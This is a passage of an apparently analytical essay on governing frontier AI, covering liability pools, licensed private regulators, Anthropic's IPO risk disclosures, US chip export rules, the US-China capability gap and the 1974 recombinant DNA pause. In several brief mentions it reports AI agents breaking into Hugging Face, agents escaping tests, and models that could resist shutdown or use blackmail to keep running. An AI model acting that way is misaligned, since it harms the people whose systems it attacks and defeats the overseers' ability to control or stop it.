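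One real advantage of a pool for AI is that it would give developers a financial reason to check each other's safety. If four developers were worth $500 billion each, and a catastrophe caused by one obliged the other three to contribute up to $100 billion each, victims could collect $800 billion instead of $500 billion. That is still only 8% of $10 trillion. The careless firm's incentive would not change, because it loses everything either way. But a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe at that firm would cost each of the others $1 billion a year on average, so they would have good reason to ask how it contains its agents. The nuclear industry developed this kind of mutual inspection, but only in response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

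Price-Anderson also shows how a backstop can go wrong. It was meant to get reactors built, and its liability cap spared their owners part of the cost of a very bad accident. Some people in the AI and insurance industries have already called for a US government liability backstop. If the government provided one without demanding safety in return, developers would have even less to lose than the firm in the example.

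### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark try to combine public goals with private expertise. Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI well, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

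Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a sufficiently low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete for customers and can invent their own methods. A regulator for banks might, for example, build software that constantly samples a bank's transactions and checks its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will lead regulators to invest in inspection tools that governments are unlikely to build, and that the regulators could work in many countries at once.

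The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities also paid for their ratings. The government in this scheme can revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but only if it can tell that the regulator is lenient. It can count crashes to judge a regulator of self-driving cars. But the first catastrophe from loss of control of AI may already be unacceptable, and until it happens, strict and lenient regulators will have the same clean record.

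A government could instead measure precursors, such as how often agents escape from tests and how quickly staff stop them. That would make the scheme more useful for frontier AI. Unlike the embedded evaluators, a licensed regulator could penalise a company that did badly. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

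American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks to the investment. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out something important, so lawyers tend to include everything. Even so, the risk section of Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 was unusually long. It fills 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the risk section of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

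Anthropic warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says AI models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running, that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next if AI builds its own successors, and that models may improve too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Mowshowitz, who was less impressed than most reporters, thinks the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety.

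The law requires companies to disclose dangers to the investment, which are not the same as dangers to the public. Anthropic had to consider whether an incident would matter to a reasonable investor, so a break-in that harms strangers but costs the company little might not have to be disclosed. The rules also do not require the company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A long list of warnings protects the company, because it makes it hard for shareholders to claim later that they were not told about a risk.

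Disclosure still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to stricter regulation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If investors believe this, they have a financial interest in the safety of developers whose shares they do not own.

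Investors still bought shares in Anthropic's IPO, which raised $81 billion and was the largest on record. Orders came to about six times the number of shares available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Customers do not seem to have been frightened off either. In October, three months after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's growth slowed that summer, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to disappointing models and stronger competition. These customers were choosing between products, and the break-ins had mostly harmed other people.

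### Measuring what investors react to

Economists use event studies to find out how investors respond to news. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market. If the market falls 2% on the day of the news, and a share that would normally fall 3% falls 8% instead, its "abnormal" return is minus 5%. The method works best when the company is listed, the news is sudden and nothing else important happens that day.

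AI incidents rarely meet these conditions. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had none until 19 November. Google's parent, Alphabet, is listed, but most of its profit comes from advertising. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and that fear, rather than concern about Bard's safety, probably explains the loss.

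Older industrial accidents offer better evidence. In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (1994), Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten studied the shares of American chemical companies after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Shares in other chemical companies also fell, but less for those that had already disclosed more about their environmental record. They interpret this as a sign that investors expected new regulation and thought these companies were better prepared for it. An accident at one company can therefore lower share prices across its industry, but largely because investors expect governments to act.

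### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Technology shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. By 19 November the Nasdaq was more than 11% lower than in early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The worst day was 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, lost 6.4%.

Analysts mostly attributed the fall in tech stocks to financial worries. Janice Quek of the research firm CFRA told NPR, in a report carried by WGCU, that people were worried about an AI bubble, how companies were financing their spending and whether it would ever pay off. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) also cited worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier might slow the construction of data centres. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic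 began trading after biggest IPO* mentioned fears of a regulatory crackdown by the new Congress and growing public hostility to AI. Jensen Huang's departure from the chipmaker Nvidia made things worse later in the month.

The timing makes danger itself an unlikely cause. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and Amodei's warning and OpenAI's second pause followed in September, yet the Nasdaq reached a record in October. Investors knew by then that the companies were struggling to control their models, but kept buying until they began to doubt the profits and then to expect restraint.

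This is not proof, because METR also published its finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on 5 November, and no event study could separate that finding's effect from the election's. The summer's incidents may also have affected prices indirectly by making voters and politicians keener on regulation. But Anthropic's valuations suggest that profits mattered more than danger or regulation. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances. The crash of 5 November then lowered the valuation by only about $200 billion more.

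If investors fear regulation more than the dangers of AI, they give a company a reason to avoid accidents that would bring in regulators. They also give it a reason to lobby against regulation, and lobbying is often cheaper than redesigning how it trains its models.

Investors may have little influence over Anthropic for now. The Irish Times reports that the company has indicated it will probably not sell new shares again for the foreseeable future. A falling share price would make its employees poorer and its borrowing more expensive, but the company already has the money from its latest sale.

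## Chip controls and the rivalry between the United States and China

Insurers and investors have done little to restrict the training of frontier models. In November 2026 the US government restricted it by limiting how much computing power companies can rent, but only for companies from China and other rival countries. The rule is instructive for people who expect powerful states to govern AI, because the same government wants US companies to build the best models.

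### Why chips are the easiest thing to control

Advanced chips are one of the few physical things a government can control if it wants to decide who can train a frontier model. They are scarce and expensive, and customs officers can count them. Methods and model weights are harder to control, because researchers take their methods to new employers and thieves can copy weights. Nvidia designs most advanced chips and relies on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make nearly all of its best ones. TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. American technology goes into almost every step, so the United States claims authority over many of these chips even when a foreign factory makes them. According to National Law Review (2026), that authority continues after a foreign company has built the chip into a server.

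The United States has used this power against China since 2022. It bans exports of Nvidia's two most advanced chip families, Blackwell and Rubin, to China. But the controls applied to the export of chips and not to their remote use, so Chinese companies rented chips in other countries over the internet. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu says that Nvidia chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

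### How 12 million units comes to about 750 chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It measures computing power in units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

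989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The limit is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), and each H100 counts for 15,832. A data centre that gives Chinese companies the use of 758 H100s is therefore over the limit. It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough.

A cluster of 758 H100s is very small by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for a large training run, the chips would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would take nearly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. A Chinese company could rent slightly less than the limit from each of several data centres and run separate experiments, but it could not use them for one enormous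 training run, because BIS adds up the chips in centres that share their work.

### Who needs a licence

The rule covers companies if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The people who supply and run the chips have the main duties.

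1. A company that sells advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies more than 12 million TPP. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.
2. The seller must ask for the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls them indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller clears up the doubt first.
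3. The data centre's operator needs a licence if it starts serving covered companies above the limit later, even if it buys no new chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
4. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, because BIS thinks they are especially likely to end up with someone else. American companies there are exempt if their suppliers report every month.

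BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them.

BIS may not have the power to do all this. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that remote computing is not an export. That advice had also cast doubt on Commerce's June letters to Anthropic. BIS had itself supported the pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January and the Senate has not voted on. Unlike the letters to Anthropic, the rule is public, and anyone can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

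BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The rule's timing also suggests that a scandal can move a government to act. Officials had known about overseas renting for years. In early November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair, and The New York Times reported that US authorities believed the woman was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities suspect of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips. Megaspeed denies diverting any. Huang resigned, and the rule came out within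 days. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the scandal, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The scandal probably explains the date, but it is less likely to explain the contents, because BIS had been promising a new chip rule since May 2025.

### A rule to stay ahead

The rule's stated aim, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Its details fit that aim but do little to make AI safe. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, but the rule doesn't require applicants to explain how they test or contain their models. American companies can train on as many chips as they can buy. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States,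 so by its terms a Chinese company could still rent them.

The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Nobody had enforced that requirement, but it was the only export rule written specifically for frontier models.

American policy on selling chips to China is harder to explain by either safety or rivalry. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, let a supplier ship China up to half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The US government takes 25% of the revenue. A Chinese company may therefore apply to have H200s delivered to its own building, although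 ten months later Washington treated remote use of 758 of them in Malaysia as a threat. Few shipments seem to get through, partly because of the American conditions and partly because Beijing is reluctant to buy. Even so, a government that feared Chinese companies might lose control of their models would be unlikely to let them buy chips for training in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticized the "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve.

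Slowing China may still make an accident less likely as a side effect. The rule also shows that governments have a means of limiting training. Washington set a numerical threshold, made sellers find out who was using their chips, and counted linked data centres together. It could apply the same method to American companies, with a licence that depended on safety.

### Smuggling and renting

The controls have gaps. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Another gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and lasted about a year. According to Quartz (2026), a source in the supply chain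 told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through this gap, though nobody knows the real number. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has said that the Beijing company Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Export controls can hurt Chinese AI companies even if some chips get through. After the Huang affair became public, Chinese companies hurried to reserve Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could act, and shares in the AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by at least 7% in a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The companies would have had little reason to hurry if smuggling were an easy substitute. By late November, Southeast Asian data centres had spare capacity, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed some releases because it lacked chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are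 under threat as models may fall behind*. These are early reports about a rule less than three weeks old.

The effect may not last. Huawei expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Training on those chips still takes more time and engineering. Before his resignation, Huang argued that the restrictions were encouraging China to build its own alternatives. He had a commercial interest in selling chips, but Huawei's progress gives his argument some support.

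### How far behind China is

Evaluators usually measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months since the American model's release. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, whose answers developers could not have used to train their models.

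CAISI's method treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success, so on a task where it succeeds half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. On hard tasks, an eight-month lead can determine whether a model is useful at all.

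The gap then narrowed. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking matched one released four months earlier. According to Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on one ranking of web programming. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

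The headline was premature. A week later UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. By September it had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's overall index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on that index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months, but noted that a recent change to the index had put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

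The American evaluators have a stake in their results, since NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, describes the centre as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, recently renamed, had stopped publishing research, had no permanent leader and had been asked to report informally to the White House. The British measurements make it unlikely that CAISI's estimates were far wrong, but outsiders now have less information to judge by.

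### Models that nobody can recall

The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. These models are cheap, and no government can switch them off. The National Law Review reported that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models. That figure overstates their share of the whole market, because many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from those companies directly. The Review also reported that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, which is far too many copies to recall.

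Safeguards don't help much either. As NIST notes, people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around them. Kimi K3 had hardly any, since it attempted every kind of attack the British and American testers asked for. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten tries. The testers took this to mean that it could break into small, badly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

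If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, controls on releasing American models delay attackers by only about half a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that defenders with access to the best closed models use that time to prepare.

Chip controls can act before a model exists but do little afterwards, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the process. China's government is better placed to stop a model's publication, since it has authority over the companies that decide to publish.

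### China's own rules

China regulated chatbots earlier than the United States did. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". In practice this is an approval system for releases, and unlike Washington's, it has a clear basis in published rules. But the Measures exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they don't cover training or internal use. They were written mainly to control what people read, and the regulators answer to the Communist Party, not to voters or independent courts.

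China has been slow to pass a broader AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The whole life cycle presumably includes training, but no text exists yet to confirm this.

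The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

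The Party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is better evidence than a speech to foreigners would be. The essay makes it harder to claim that China's leaders have never heard of loss of control or think it is an American fantasy. But publishing an essay does not commit China to act, and China also has an interest in rules that would slow the country in the lead. No Chinese company is known to have had to stop a training run because of such fears.

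### What Trump and Xi agreed

The presidents of the United States and China met twice in autumn 2026. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could matter a great deal if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and broke into systems in the other.

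They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements from the talks don't include that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

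The two countries have put in writing a dialogue, a channel for incidents and a general principle. The only evidence for the most specific promise is one official's word. A narrower commitment that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 is better documented, because both governments' written accounts said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments limits what AI either country may train.

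In the same month that the United States and China held talks in Shenzhen on how to control AI together, Washington issued the chip rule to try to keep China from building it. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, and threatened "necessary measures" in return.

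### "If we do not build it, China will"

People use this sentence against almost any limit on American AI. How true it is depends mostly on how far behind the rival is, as with a pause by a single company.

The record of 2026 is the best evidence that China would take the lead if American companies stopped developing AI. Chinese companies matched American models within four to eight months, despite export controls and with much less computing power. The Chinese government wants them to succeed, and neither its own rules nor any agreement it has signed would stop them. If American companies halted for two years and Chinese companies kept up their pace, China would be ahead for most of that time.

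But catching up is easier than leading. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several Chinese companies deny relying on it. To the extent that the agencies are right, an American halt would also deprive Chinese developers of the models they learn from. If the gap were eight months, China would need eight months to catch up at the pace the Americans had kept, and sixteen at half that pace. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because Chinese companies have never had to advance the frontier for long without an American model to follow.

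In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines the reasons people in Washington give for expecting China to win and finds most of them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the chips China lacks. People also worry that Chinese researchers will go home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Several people told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down later. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

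That is a serious weakness, because waiting for a large enough lead makes no sense if the lead will never be large enough. Still, Qian's evidence supports only a limited slowdown. With a lead of about eight months, the United States could slow down for several months with little risk of falling behind, and chip controls might extend that time somewhat. It could not be as confident about stopping alone for years.

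The argument also assumes that it is better for America to build advanced AI first. That is plausible for cyberweapons or surveillance, where it matters a great deal who has the tool. It is much less plausible for a system that neither country could control, since an American superintelligence that escaped its makers would not protect anyone from a Chinese one. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States with better evidence, because American companies are already ahead and the American president has called the danger a hoax.

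## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and other research held back

In July 1974, eleven American biologists, several of whom had helped invent a new way of combining genes, asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with it. Researchers stopped, although no government had ordered them to. People who think a useful technology can be held back often cite this case. But most of the experiments went ahead within a few years under official rules, so people who trust regulation cite it too.

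### Berg's letter

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, join the pieces and put the result into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. One of the pieces is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The bacterium biologists used most was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut.

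Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University who was working with genes from a tumour virus, was the first to hold back. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli* and from there into laboratory staff. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E. coli* a plasmid that made it resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline. Worried biologists then wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice.

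In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the DNA from spreading. Berg's group admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might mean some worthwhile experiments never happened.

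Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* mentions a forerunner from 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. They asked only for secrecy, though, and the physicists continued their experiments.

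### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that researchers should match containment to the estimated risk, starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as they learned more. Researchers doing the safest experiments only had to wear a lab coat and not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory, while those doing the riskiest had to work behind air locks and shower on the way out.

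Agreement became much easier once biologists realised they could breed weakened bacteria and plasmids that would hardly survive outside a laboratory. They expected this to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They still put off some work, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its guidelines, which combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, so a spill of 10 billion would leave about 100 alive. At EK3, researchers also had to check this survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, since it paid for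 the vast majority of the research, but private companies followed them only by choice.

### The Cambridge city council

Berg's group answered to nobody outside science, and nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar had a professional interest in the result. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to this in the summer of 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of the city. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings at which Harvard biologists disagreed about the danger. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 experiments in the city, and later extended the halt.

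The council also appointed a review board of local residents, most of them without scientific training. They questioned experts for months and reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these conditions into law in February. The law covered private companies as well as Harvard, and it is an exception to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the legal controls proposed at the time passed. Biotechnology firms moved to Cambridge anyway, and the city is now one of the industry's main centres.

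This is weak evidence about what voters would do with AI, because the residents ended up agreeing with most of the scientists. But they took about half a year and settled on a moderate rule, which counts against the worry that ordinary people can't judge a technical risk and will ban whatever frightens them.

### How the rules loosened

The NIH could amend its guidelines as evidence came in. In 1977 a meeting of specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in late 1978 and several more times after that, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

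Lobbying and competition mattered as well as the evidence. Biologists lobbied Congress against stricter laws, and several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in 1977 by using a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. A Harvard team had to take its work on the human gene to a military laboratory in England because the work required P4 containment. The company Genentech won the race by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less.

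James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. He had a point, since the danger turned out to be minimal. But the signatories could not have known that in 1974, and finding out disrupted research fairly little. The full pause lasted seven months, although some experiments had to wait for years. Because the danger was minimal, the case is poor evidence that this kind of containment would work against something really dangerous.

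Nobody governed recombinant DNA in 1974. The scientists stopped first, and officials wrote the rules afterwards, largely from the scientists' own proposals. This order of events gives little support to the view that abstaining from AI is unnecessary because somebody will govern it. The case is also evidence that abstention is possible, at least for a few kinds of experiment over a few months. Researchers gave up making certain organisms, not just releasing them, which is more than the EU, California or New York asks of AI developers. The case does not support permanent renunciation, because Berg's group never asked for that and its moratorium included a condition for ending.

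### A treaty and a secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, Bill Joy's model for relinquishment, took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969. That decision was easier because it had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little use for biological ones.

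The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, describes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) how it developed antibiotic-resistant germs. Berg's group had asked scientists worldwide to put off similar experiments. Alibek writes that he had long believed the Americans were cheating too.

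In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Within a year the American government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. The convention has no inspectors, and complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

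The convention therefore changed what some states did, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union, the state that mattered most. How discouraging this is for AI depends on the kind of danger. No Soviet leader decided to use these weapons in a war, so they did limited harm. A secret superintelligence project could end in loss of control even if nobody decided to use the system as a weapon, so a single cheater would matter more. This is one reason people who draft treaties on superintelligence care so much about inspection.

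### Bacteria that nobody has made

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things overwhelmingly use one form. Their proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that this frightens biologists because immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise particular shapes, so they might not work on a mirror bacterium. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but it might have almost no natural enemies.

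In December 2024 a group of scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Some of them had wanted to build such organisms themselves. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four leaders of a large mirror-cell project funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. The group recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They included even bacteria with built-in weaknesses, rejecting the solution that had let biologists resume recombinant DNA work in 1975. They would let research on single mirror molecules continue, because these are useful in medicine and cannot reproduce.

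Other scientists have mostly agreed. According to a report in *Science*, quoted in slides presented to the National Academies, nobody at a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweigh the risks. Think Global Health reports that researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments first, then stronger government action, which is much the same order as in the 1970s.

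*Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and asked for a global moratorium.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in that category. Researchers whose federally funded work falls into the category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to do so can lead to a loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Like the NIH's 1976 rules, the policy works through federal funding and doesn't cover privately funded work, which would take further legislation to stop, according to another footnote. Purely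 computational design of new organisms also remains legal in most cases.

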